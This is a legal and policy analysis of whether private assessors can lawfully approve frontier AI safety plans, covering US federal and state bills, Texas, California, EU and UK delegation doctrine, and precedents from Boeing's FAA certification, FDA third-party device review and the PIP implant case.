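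The enacted law does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or deploy a model in California. Designating an IVO does not mean the state endorses the models the IVO examines. If a model harms someone, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the resulting lawsuit. A court would probably have admitted much of that evidence without the statute.

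The law therefore neither compels developers to hire an IVO, as Hadfield and Clark propose, nor rewards them for hiring one, as Ball proposes. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a voluntary framework and says it takes effect on 1 January. A developer might still hire an IVO to reassure customers or prepare for a federal mandate, but the statute gives it little other reason to.

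### AB 1405 and the Illinois audits

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The registry is for auditors generally, while the IVO designation under SB 813 is for those with particular expertise in assessing risk. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she sees the two laws as a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits.

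California's legislature began with the auditors because it had struggled to pass audit requirements. By July 2026 it had considered several bills that would have required independent audits and enacted none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Industry groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 had called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and asked for professional standards, certification and penalties for misconduct. The committee concluded that audit bills were failing because nobody had settled who could perform an audit or what standards auditors should apply.

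The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 without settling those questions, and the governor indicated that he would sign it. By mid-September, Saxena listed Illinois with California and New York as states with frontier safety laws. SB 315 resembles California's SB 53 but also requires an annual audit of large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The developer hires the auditor, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although few such standards exist for frontier AI.

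The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. State officials can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary. The FRONTIER Act requires nearly the same contents in its annual audit, including the lead auditor's signature.

| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | What it judges | Legal effect |
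|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from licensed firms | Whether the plan and safeguards are adequate | The developer must respond and publish; only the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model |
| FRONTIER Act, annual auditor | The developer; no licence needed | Whether the developer follows its plan | Publication, and evidence for a penalty case |
| SB 813, 2025 drafts | The developer, from bodies the Attorney General designated | Whether a model meets the private body's requirements | First a defence to injury claims, then a presumption of reasonable care |
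| SB 813 as enacted | The developer, if it wants an assessor at all | Risks, and internal controls needed to comply with state law | Relevant evidence in a lawsuit |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Whether the developer complies with the law | Access for state officials and a public summary |

The developer chooses the assessor in every row of the table and normally pays it too, which raises problems of independence whatever powers the assessor has. None of these schemes makes release conditional on a private assessor's judgement.

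### Private firms or government examiners

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues for private assessors on the grounds that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and leaving them fixed will not work. Competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) could improve their methods without waiting for the law to be amended. The government would hold them all to one public standard and remove those whose work failed in practice.

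Competition improves quality only if someone can tell good work from bad. A government can compare workplace inspectors by counting accidents, but catastrophes from frontier models are hopefully too rare for this, so an IVO with worthless methods could keep a clean record for years. The Under Secretary could detect poor work by having another firm repeat an assessment or by studying incidents that fell short of catastrophe. Both methods would require the government to have enough expertise to recognise a better result, and the private market was partly meant to supply that expertise.

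Fathom's examples from other fields offer limited support for SB 813. Its arguments for the bill, recorded by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, cited American accounting standards, federal cybersecurity frameworks and the LEED scheme for green buildings. The private board behind the accounting standards writes rules but does not judge individual companies. A government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, produces the cybersecurity frameworks. LEED involves private certification, but a building that wastes electricity endangers far fewer people than an AI model that helps with a biological weapon.

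Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues for considering government-run assessment instead. She writes for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and was responding to a plan that OpenAI published in June, but her point applies equally to the FRONTIER Act. Licensed private assessors are useful when there is too much work for officials to handle. For example, accredited private firms carry out security assessments of the many companies that want to sell cloud services to federal agencies. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so government examiners could perhaps start sooner, stay more independent, and work more easily with classified information.

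The FRONTIER Act's schedule supports Khan's argument. Five very large developers, with one report each every six months, would produce ten scheduled reports a year. If three IVOs shared that work, each would have one or two clients, and losing one could cost a firm half its income or more. Khan acknowledges that new model versions and in-house uses could multiply the workload, and she thinks a mix of public and private assessors would be reasonable.

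The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, is not ready to serve as a public assessor. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. Khan thinks getting computing power would be easier than hiring people whom AI companies pay far more or building secure facilities for classified tests. Most qualified candidates would come from the companies they would examine, so a public assessor would also need conflict-of-interest rules.

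Khan also warns about missed deadlines. OpenAI's plan would require a CAISI evaluation before release but would let the developer proceed if CAISI ran out of time, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. She suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission. Such an extension would suit version D too.

The main argument for private assessors is that they could reduce political interference. Sexton thinks they might shield decisions from the White House and keep pace with the industry, whereas agencies can take years. He treats the Fable 5 directive as a warning of what happens when release depends on a company's relations with the administration. But as he points out, the FRONTIER Act leaves the emergency decision with the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, so IVOs would protect the evidence from politics more than they would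 protect the decision. Sexton does not choose between CAISI and IVOs, but he calls for compulsory vetting under either.

Because there are so few developers, government examiners seem better suited to judge whether a plan is adequate, provided Congress funds them. Private firms could still run specialised tests and report the results. Dario Amodei's proposal for a federal agency comes close to this division. Under the proposal, a qualified third party would do the testing, according to the June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

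The choice of assessor matters more legally if the assessor's judgement takes effect immediately. A statute could authorise CAISI's examiners to give interim approval without raising private nondelegation issues, but giving an IVO the same power would raise the difficulties of version C.

### What happens in January 2027

Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would add audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any federal bill not enacted by then, including the FRONTIER Act and the 2025 testing bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal,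 lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Trahan will be better placed than Obernolte to set the terms of a new bill.

A new federal act could override the state laws, which do not lapse. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about safety disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. SB 813 might survive, because it imposes no duties on developers. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one.

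Khan warned that OpenAI's plan could cancel state laws before the federal system worked, and the July bill has the same problem. It doesn't delay its override, so states could lose their powers as soon as the bill became law. Developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not have to retain an IVO until at least a year after the first suitable licence was issued. Illinois could therefore lose its compulsory audits well before any IVO had written a report.

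## Limits in American state law, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The private nondelegation doctrine that divides the Fifth and Sixth Circuits restrains only the federal government. If Texas or California had a state regulator approve safety plans, the state's own constitution would determine how much of that work a private body could do. The European Union has a comparable doctrine, which dates from a 1950s dispute over scrap metal. United Kingdom courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much, so the question there is usually what Parliament has authorised.

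### The eight factors in Texas

In 1993 the Texas legislature let a cotton growers' organisation create a private foundation to eradicate the boll weevil, a beetle that was costing the state's growers about $20 million a year. Growers in each zone voted on whether to take part and how much to pay, but the foundation chose the methods and could borrow without limit. A grower who paid more than ten days late had to destroy the crop, even if it had no weevils. Within 21 months, growers in the Lower Rio Grande Valley voted to end the programme, but they still received bills for the $9 million the foundation had borrowed.

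The Texas Supreme Court held the law unconstitutional in 1997. Its opinion, reproduced as FindLaw's *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation, Inc. v. Lewellen*, notes that state courts had frequently struck down private delegations while the US Supreme Court upheld many. Utah's highest court, for example, had rejected a law that let a utility veto a rate plan adopted by its own regulator. The state cases followed no common standard, so the Texas court wrote one, in the form of eight questions:

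1. Does a state agency or another branch of government meaningfully review the private body's actions?
2. Do the people affected have adequate representation in its decisions?
3. Does it only make rules, or does it also apply the law to particular people?
4. Does it have a financial or other personal interest that may conflict with its public task?
5. Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties?
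6. Is the delegation narrow in duration, extent and subject matter?
7. Does the body have special qualifications or training for the task?
8. Has the legislature given it sufficient standards to follow?

A delegation does not have to satisfy all eight factors. The foundation failed most of them, and a concurring justice called it "little more than a posse". The state's Commissioner of Agriculture had no say over its charges or its debts, and its board consisted of cotton growers with money at stake. Some justices feared that the test would endanger many useful arrangements. *Delegations to Private Entities*, an article on the later cases, concludes that those fears were probably overstated. The legislature soon amended the boll weevil law, and the programme continued.

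Three years later the court applied the test to a law that closely resembles version C. Texas had let owners of large tracts outside certain cities write their own plans for protecting water quality. Owners with 500 to 1,000 acres needed the state environmental agency's approval first, but those with 1,000 acres or more only had to record a plan, certified by an engineer, in the county's deed records. A recorded plan took effect immediately and overrode any conflicting city rule. The agency then had 120 days to review the plan, and could reject it only if it would not reasonably achieve one of two goals in the statute. An owner could keep building while appealing a rejection, and the agency had to prove its case in court.

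In *FM Properties Operating Co. v. City of Austin*, Baker (2000) wrote for a six-to-three majority that this review was not meaningful. The statute required an owner to correct a bad plan only as far as "reasonably feasible and practical", and corrections became less feasible as construction went on. A regulator could face the same problem when reviewing a deployed AI model that customers already depend on.

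The dissenters thought the law delegated nothing, because it only let owners choose a different set of rules for their own land. Baker replied that the owners were writing part of those rules, and that the results would affect neighbours and people downstream. An AI developer who argued that an interim approval affects nobody else would get a similar answer.

| Factor | Boll weevil law | Water quality law | Version C |
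|---|---|---|---|
| Public review | Against | Heavily against | Depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model |
| Representation | For | Against | Against, unless the public can comment |
| Applying law to individuals | Against | For | Against, since the assessor judges named companies |
| Conflicting interest | Against | Heavily against | Against if the developer chooses and pays the assessor |
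| Criminal powers | Not weighed | For | For |
| Narrow scope | Inconclusive | Against | For, since each approval covers one plan for 90 days |
| Qualifications | Against, but excused | Neutral | For, if licences require expertise |
| Standards | Against | Neutral | For with fixed tests, against if plans need only be "adequate" |

Baker gave most weight to public review and conflicting interests. Version C does better than the water law on review as long as the developer can still withdraw the model, because the regulator can revoke an approval at any time and the permission ends if the regulator says nothing.

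The water law created a conflict of interest similar to the one in the recent American AI bills, because the landowner hired the engineer who certified the plan, much as a developer would hire its assessor. The court gave the owners some credit for using an engineer, since engineers have professional duties beyond their employers' interests, but it still struck down the law. A Texas court would probably uphold version C if it covered only models the developer can switch off and if the state appointed and paid the assessor. If the developer paid, the outcome would be much less certain, and a scheme that also covered published weights would probably fail.

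The environmental agency had rejected two water plans, but this made no difference to a facial challenge. As in federal court, evidence that an AI regulator was understaffed would probably matter only in a challenge to a particular approval.

A Texas regulator could not avoid the test by using its general rulemaking power to hire an outside approver. According to a 2017 opinion by the Texas Attorney General, the same analysis applies whether the legislature or an agency delegates power to a private body.

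The court has accepted narrower private roles. In 1998 it let two private or specialist organisations decide who counted as a "qualified neutral arbitrator" in disputes over public employment. The task was small and within their expertise, and the words "qualified" and "neutral" were specific enough to guide their decisions. Asking a laboratory to determine whether a model passes a named cyber test is a similarly small task.

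### California's two requirements

Judges in California ask fewer questions and defer more to the legislature. In the leading case, residents of Alhambra, a small city next to Los Angeles, proposed an ordinance to pay its firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. Alhambra's council refused to hold a vote, arguing that the ordinance would let officials elsewhere set its wages.

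Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Kugler v. Yocum*, Tobriner (1968) rejected that argument. The legislative body must itself settle the "truly fundamental issues" and provide safeguards so that others carry out its policy as intended. Alhambra would have settled the fundamental issue by choosing parity with Los Angeles. A third party, "whether private or governmental", could then help apply the policy. Courts would step in only after a "total abdication" by the legislature.

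The ordinance had few written safeguards, but Tobriner found one in Los Angeles's incentives, since the city had to pay the wages it set and had no more reason to overpay firefighters than Alhambra did. The legislature may rely on an outside body if it can expect that body to do its job reasonably. The ruling also allows a kind of floating reference, because Alhambra's minimum wage would change whenever Los Angeles changed its own.

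Later cases kept both requirements. According to Capitol Weekly, a publication on California politics, the rule from a 1983 case about mobile home parks is that a delegation is unconstitutional if the legislature leaves fundamental policy to others or fails to give adequate direction for carrying it out.

A California appeals court found such a failure in 1971, in a state law that let panels dominated by the timber industry write the rules for logging. The court held that the law lacked the necessary standards and denied due process "to the affected public", according to ELR's summary, *Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors* (1971). In federal court, due process offers little to people exposed to a lenient assessor's mistakes, but a California court following *Bayside* might at least hear their claims.

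For version C, the fundamental issue is how much catastrophic risk a developer may impose on other people. A statute that required "adequate" plans and let licensed assessors decide what that meant would come close to delegating that issue to them. The assessors would instead be applying a settled policy if the statute set the acceptable level of risk or required the regulator to set it by rule. With that addition, a California court would probably uphold version C, because expiry, revocation and re-review are the kind of safeguards called for in *Kugler*.

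Being paid by developers would count against an assessor in court, because the assessor gains repeat business by being lenient and does not bear the consequences of its mistakes. A court could still uphold the scheme if the regulator's own checks made up for these incentives. The issue does not arise under SB 813, because its assessors do not approve anything.

### Meroni and the limits on discretion in the European Union

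In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, ran a scheme to subsidise imported scrap metal, funded by a levy on steelmakers. It left much of the work to two bodies formed under Belgian private law, which also decided what steelmakers owed. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment, and the Court of Justice annulled the demand in 1958.

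The Court allowed some delegation to private bodies, on conditions that Kozina, Martinić and Mihalić describe. The delegating authority must delegate expressly, because courts will not presume delegation, and it cannot pass on powers it does not have. It may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can strictly review against objective criteria. Simoncini (2025) adds that the delegate must remain entirely under the delegating institution's supervision.

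The Court was mainly concerned with discretion. In the passage that Patrin (2021) reproduces, it reasoned that delegating clearly defined powers does not appreciably change the outcome, but that a delegate with wide discretion replaces the delegator's choices with its own, which "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility".

The High Authority's representative could make the private bodies' decisions subject to the Authority's approval, but the Court held that this veto was not enough control. In the American telephone subsidy case, by contrast, Kagan was satisfied that private recommendations could not take effect without the agency's consent. Under *Meroni*, version D is vulnerable as well as version C if the delegate has wide discretion. Even version B might be vulnerable if officials merely decided whether to block the delegate's choices.

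The Court relaxed the doctrine for public bodies in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, power to ban or restrict short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The United Kingdom, then a member state, argued that this gave ESMA the kind of discretion *Meroni* forbids.

The Court disagreed because the legislation closely limited the power. Out-Law News (2014), a law firm's news service, explains that ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or to the stability of the financial system had cross-border implications, and only if national authorities had taken no measures or inadequate ones. ESMA had to consult others first, and its measures lapsed after three months unless it renewed them.

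In its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union describes ESMA's powers as "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review. In the judgment, the Court also addressed *Romano* (1981), where it had held, as Simoncini recounts, that such bodies could not be given power to make binding general rules. It answered that the EU's treaties expressly provide for general measures by EU agencies.

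An interim approval that lapses after 90 days has the same kind of time limit as ESMA's bans. But the Court pointed out that ESMA is an EU body created by the legislature, whereas the bodies in *Meroni* were private. An EU agency with interim approval powers could rely directly on the 2014 judgment, but a private assessor would have to show that its power was at least as tightly confined.

### What the AI Act lets private bodies do

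The AI Act already gives private bodies a form of approval power over some high-risk AI systems, but not over frontier models. Providers of these systems need a certificate from a notified body before selling them. A notified body is a testing and certification organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated and notified to the European Commission.

For most of the uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider checks its own system. The main exception is biometrics, including systems that identify people at a distance, where providers need a notified body to assess the system unless they fully apply harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require a notified body too.

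A notified body's certificate takes effect without a separate decision by an official. It can last up to four years for the uses listed in the Act and five for AI in regulated products, and can be extended after reassessment. This gives a notified body more power than an assessor has under version C, where the assessor's approval lapses after 90 days unless the regulator confirms it. The Act offsets this power with other controls. Notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess and carry liability insurance. The national authority can suspend or withdraw a designation, the Commission can investigate a body's competence, and market surveillance authorities can order a dangerous system off the market even if it has a certificate. The Act also requires that providers be able to appeal a notified body's decision.

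The Court of Justice has never struck down this model under *Meroni*, and the litigation over defective breast implants concerned what a notified body must inspect, not whether it may certify. The best explanation is that a notified body applies requirements the legislature has set out in some detail. This explanation fits electrical safety well, but it fits a duty to manage risks to fundamental rights less well because that duty requires judgement.

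The Act also allows interim approval, which only a public authority can give. For exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health, a market surveillance authority may let a high-risk system onto the market for a limited period while its assessment continues. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. It then informs the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within 15 days, the Act deems the authorisation justified.

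General-purpose models, including frontier models, come under a separate chapter of the Act that does not use notified bodies. The Commission supervises their providers, mainly through its AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not need a licence or certificate before release.

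Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint experts to carry out the evaluation, including members of its scientific advisory panel. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. The experts can report that a model is dangerous, but only the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts' role is closest to version A, although the Commission decides whether to intervene, not whether to approve.

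### Whether the AI Office approves safety frameworks

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety and security chapter requires each signatory to write a safety plan, called a Safety and Security Framework. The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so. The Office therefore normally has the framework at least about a week before release.

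The Office receives the framework and can assess it, but does not approve it. Neither the Code nor the Act requires the developer to wait for the Office's response before releasing a model. The developer must also send the Office a separate report on each model, normally by the time of release. If the Office thinks a framework is poor, it can ask for more documents, evaluate the model under Article 92 or have the Commission request changes.

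If the AI Office does not respond to a developer's framework, that does not count as approval, because the Commission can still act later. In August 2025 the Commission and the board of member states endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, but the endorsement did not cover any developer's own framework. A company that does not sign the Code must show the Commission other adequate means of complying. Like a signatory, it needs no approval before release.

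The Commission therefore could not ask a private assessor to give interim approval under the present Act. It has no power to approve frameworks, and under *Meroni* it cannot delegate a power it lacks. The EU legislature would first have to require developers to obtain approval. If it then let an assessor decide whether a developer's systemic risks were "acceptable", the Court would probably object because the assessor's choices would replace the Commission's. Interim approval would have a reasonable chance of being upheld if the law listed the tests and passing scores, kept the assessor under the Commission's supervision and let courts review each decision.

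### British law and the power to contract out

The United Kingdom has no statute that requires approval of frontier safety plans. Parliament could pass one that lets a private body give interim or even permanent approval, and no court could hold the Act unconstitutional. A regulator, however, would face legal difficulty if it tried to share a power without clear authority.

When Parliament gives someone a power, British courts presume that they must use it personally. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board with disciplinary powers over dockers had left suspensions to the port manager. The Court of Appeal held the suspensions invalid. Lord Justice Denning added that the board could not ratify them afterwards, because it had no power to authorise the manager to make them in the first place. A British regulator that wanted to use version B without statutory authority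 would have to treat the delegate's view as advice and make its own decision.

Two cases about cinemas are closer to private approval. Local councils licensed cinemas and could attach conditions to the licences. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council had banned any film that lacked a certificate from the British Board of Film Censors, a private body founded by the film industry. The court held the condition invalid because the council had left the decision to the Board. In *Mills v London County Council* (1925), the court upheld a condition that allowed uncertified films if the council expressly consented.

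After *Mills*, a film with the Board's certificate could normally open before any councillor had seen it. This looks like version C, in which a private certificate takes effect at once and a public authority can overrule a refusal. But councils had broad power to choose licence conditions. A regulator with equally broad power might be able to accept an assessor's certificate for some models. *Mills* would not support doing so if the statute required the regulator itself to approve each plan.

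Ministers have more freedom to share work with their own officials. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company objected that a civil servant, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal held that Parliament knows ministers cannot take every decision themselves, so an official's decision counts in law as the minister's, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. The principle does not apply if Parliament intended the minister to decide personally. On that ground, the Supreme Court in 2020 quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s.

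Under *Carltona*, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, could approve plans on a minister's behalf. The principle does not extend to private assessors, because they are not the minister's officials and Parliament cannot hold the minister to account for their decisions in the same way.

The Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 can close that gap. A minister may make an order allowing an outside person to carry out a statutory function that the minister's own officials could carry out. The same applies to the functions of an "office-holder", meaning the holder of certain offices created by statute. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the order. The minister or office-holder then authorises a particular contractor for up to ten years. They can revoke the authorisation at any time and can still perform the function themselves.

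The Act excludes some functions altogether:

- the judicial work of courts and tribunals;
- functions that necessarily affect an individual's liberty;
- powers to enter, search or seize property, with limited exceptions;
- the making of secondary legislation.

Approving a safety plan falls outside all four, but an assessor could not be given the power to search a developer's offices in this way. Many regulators are corporate bodies rather than office-holders, so Parliament may have to extend the Act to them. It did so for Ofcom, the communications regulator. In 2004 Ofcom contracted out much of its regulation of broadcast advertising to the industry's Advertising Standards Authority but kept backstop powers.

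The law generally treats a contractor's acts under the 1994 Act as the minister's own. An assessor's approval would therefore be valid from the start, but re-review would be harder because the minister could withdraw the approval only under whatever power of revocation the AI statute contains. An order under the 1994 Act also cannot create a new kind of approval, so Parliament would still have to provide for interim approvals and their expiry. British courts have reviewed private bodies that perform public functions since the 1987 *Datafin* case on takeovers, so a developer could ask a court to review the assessor's decision.

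### What each system would require

The requirements below are for a private assessor that gives an interim approval before any official has looked at the plan.

| System | Permission | What the assessor may judge | Public control | Prospects for version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Texas** | A state statute | Plans, under sufficient standards | Review that can still change the result | Fair if the model is withdrawable and the developer does not pay the assessor |
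| **California** | A state statute that settles the acceptable risk | How that policy applies to a plan | Safeguards against abuse | Good |
| **European Union** | A new approval duty and an express delegation | Clearly defined tests | Continuing supervision and judicial review | Poor for a whole plan, fair for fixed tests |
| **United Kingdom** | An Act, with a contracting-out order if the Act does not name the assessor | Whatever Parliament allows | Whatever the Act provides, plus judicial review | Good with authority, poor without it |

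Fixed tests would help most in the European Union, because they remove the discretion that *Meroni* forbids. In Texas, changing who pays the assessor would help more than fixed tests. British law would require neither fixed tests nor a change in who pays if Parliament had clearly authorised the scheme, so a British drafter would have to add both as a matter of policy.

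## What happened when other safety regulators delegated approval

Even if a legislature can lawfully delegate approval, it still has to ask whether the delegate would do the job well. No regulator has delegated approval of frontier AI safety plans, so the evidence must come from other fields. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and factory pollution have relied on private examiners for years.

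These examiners have very different amounts of power. Outside reviewers of American medical devices only make recommendations, as in version A. Boeing's certifying staff and Europe's notified bodies issue certificates themselves, as in version C but without the expiry date. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat only report what they measure and do not approve anything.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

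The FAA lets approved companies do certification work on its behalf under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). At Boeing, a unit of company employees does this work. FAA (2026) describes the unit as an independent group within Boeing that represents the agency. Its members apply the FAA's rules, but Boeing pays their salaries.

Some of this work involves judging whether a new aircraft design is safe. The unit can also check that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and issue its airworthiness certificate, the last step before delivery. Judging a developer's safety plan is more like judging a design than checking a finished aircraft.

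The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts the two crashes that followed. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading activated MCAS, flight-control software that kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

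The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the main finding of the final report, which the committee's majority staff wrote. The finding blames Boeing engineers' faulty assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee also identified a contributing factor it called conflicted representation, meaning that Boeing employees who did the FAA's work had divided loyalties. Some of them knew of possible safety problems and did not alert the agency. This failure is the part of the disaster that delegation most plausibly caused.

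Much of the rest could have happened without delegation. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation of MCAS, and a government engineer might have accepted that assumption too. The report, as quoted by Good Morning America, also found that Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. Concealment like this misleads any examiner who relies on the company's documents. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement that let it avoid prosecution, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. That group was staffed by FAA employees, and the agency had not delegated its work.

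FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, told the House committee that the certification system was not broken but conceded that it could be better.

Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act required the FAA to check assumptions about pilots before delegating findings on critical design features, and gave the agency a say in who joins a company's ODA unit. It also forbade managers to interfere with the unit's work and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. In February 2024 an expert panel created under the Act found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated its managers' opportunities to retaliate against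 unit members, who were still Boeing employees.

### Alternating weeks at Boeing's factories

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. The FAA then announced that, from 29 September 2025, Boeing could again issue certificates for some aircraft of both types, alternating weeks with the FAA (FAA, 2025).

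This arrangement allowed an unusually good comparison, because the aircraft came from the same production system and alternating between Boeing and the FAA evened out any gradual change in its quality. In July 2026 the FAA reported that production quality over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificate. From 20 July it let Boeing issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

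The comparison is limited because Boeing knew which weeks were its own and knew that the FAA was deciding whether to trust it again. The FAA had also put more inspectors on the production process, so the result shows how Boeing behaved under heavy surveillance. Airways points out that the restored power covers individual aircraft, not the approval of type designs. Boeing's staff can evidently check an aircraft against a fixed design about as well as officials can, but this is little evidence of whether they would have questioned the design of MCAS.

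Certification by officials had not prevented production failures either. American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s* reports that a side panel failed in flight on a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. At the time, the FAA was issuing every 737 MAX certificate itself.

### Outside reviewers of American medical devices

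The FDA's outside review programme covers devices that reach the market through a 510(k), a filing in which the manufacturer argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

Few manufacturers choose an outside reviewer. 510k Database's *Third-Party Review* counts 3,434 outside reviews among 166,200 filings since 1980, or about 2.1%. This slightly understates the programme's share, because Congress created the programme only in 1997. But the database counts only 60 outside reviews in 2025, under 2% of the roughly 3,600 filings in an average year.

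The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) gives figures for October 2022 to March 2026. The times below are averages in calendar days, and each fiscal year starts in October.

| Fiscal year | Filings accepted | Days from the reviewer's receipt to the FDA's decision | Days under FDA review | Decided within the FDA's 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | 158 | 31 | 87% |
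| 2024 | 68 | 149 | 29 | 84% |
| 2025 | 67 | 141 | 41 | 71% |
| 2026, first half | 43 | 106 | 17 | 90% |

The apparent improvement in 2026 is probably exaggerated, because 15 of the 43 filings were still pending and the slow ones will raise the average. In every year, most of the time passed before the FDA had the file or while the agency waited for more information. Manufacturers spent some of that time correcting deficiencies the reviewer had found.

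The programme looked faster when it was smaller or newer. An FDA official quoted in The Gray Sheet's *FDA's Third-Party Review Program* said the agency cleared filings with an outside review at more than three times the rate of comparable direct filings. According to In Compliance Magazine, the agency's first performance report covered 18 filings, which took 80 days on average.

The FDA does not publish how often it repeats the reviewers' work, but it evidently did so often enough to want to stop. Citeline's *Third-Party Review* describes an FDA plan under which, within three years, almost no low- or moderate-risk file from a certified reviewer would need substantial re-review. In the recent data, the FDA asked for more information 64 times on 233 completed files, roughly once for every four. This shows that it still reads some files closely, but not how many hours staff spent on the others.

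The reviewers recommended clearing the device in all 233 of those files. The FDA cleared 203 and found nine not equivalent. The other 21 ended in some other way, mostly because the manufacturer withdrew. The FDA therefore disagreed with the reviewer on about 4% of the 212 files it decided on the merits.

A reviewer that never recommends refusal may be too lenient, since the manufacturer chooses and pays it. But the manufacturer can also fix its file or give up before the reviewer sends anything to the FDA, so weak files may never appear in the count. If an AI regulator's assessors passed every plan they reported on, the regulator would need to know which plans developers had changed or abandoned before the assessors reported to judge whether they were too lenient.

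The nine disagreements are a small number, but the FDA found them only because it still made its own decisions. If it repeated less of the reviewers' work, it would save more staff time but would probably catch fewer such cases. According to BioWorld, the programme may never have taken as much work off the FDA as people hoped.

The market for reviewers is also small. The FDA lists nine organisations, but two of them handled 244 of the 255 filings accepted in the period. If a programme open to thousands of device filings sustains only two busy reviewers, the few frontier developers may not sustain many more.

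### PIP and its notified body

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants across Europe with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm. As PIP's notified body, TÜV assessed its quality system, the internal procedures that were supposed to make every implant match the approved design. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP became insolvent, and many women who had received the implants sought compensation from TÜV.

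One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued in Germany. According to her account in Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*, TÜV visited PIP only eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected business records or had the implants inspected. Two German courts dismissed her claim, and a further appeal led to questions for the EU's Court of Justice about what the medical devices directive required of TÜV.

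In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), decided on 16 February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The law firm Bristows explains that the Court left notified bodies an appropriate degree of discretion, subject to a general duty to act with all due diligence.

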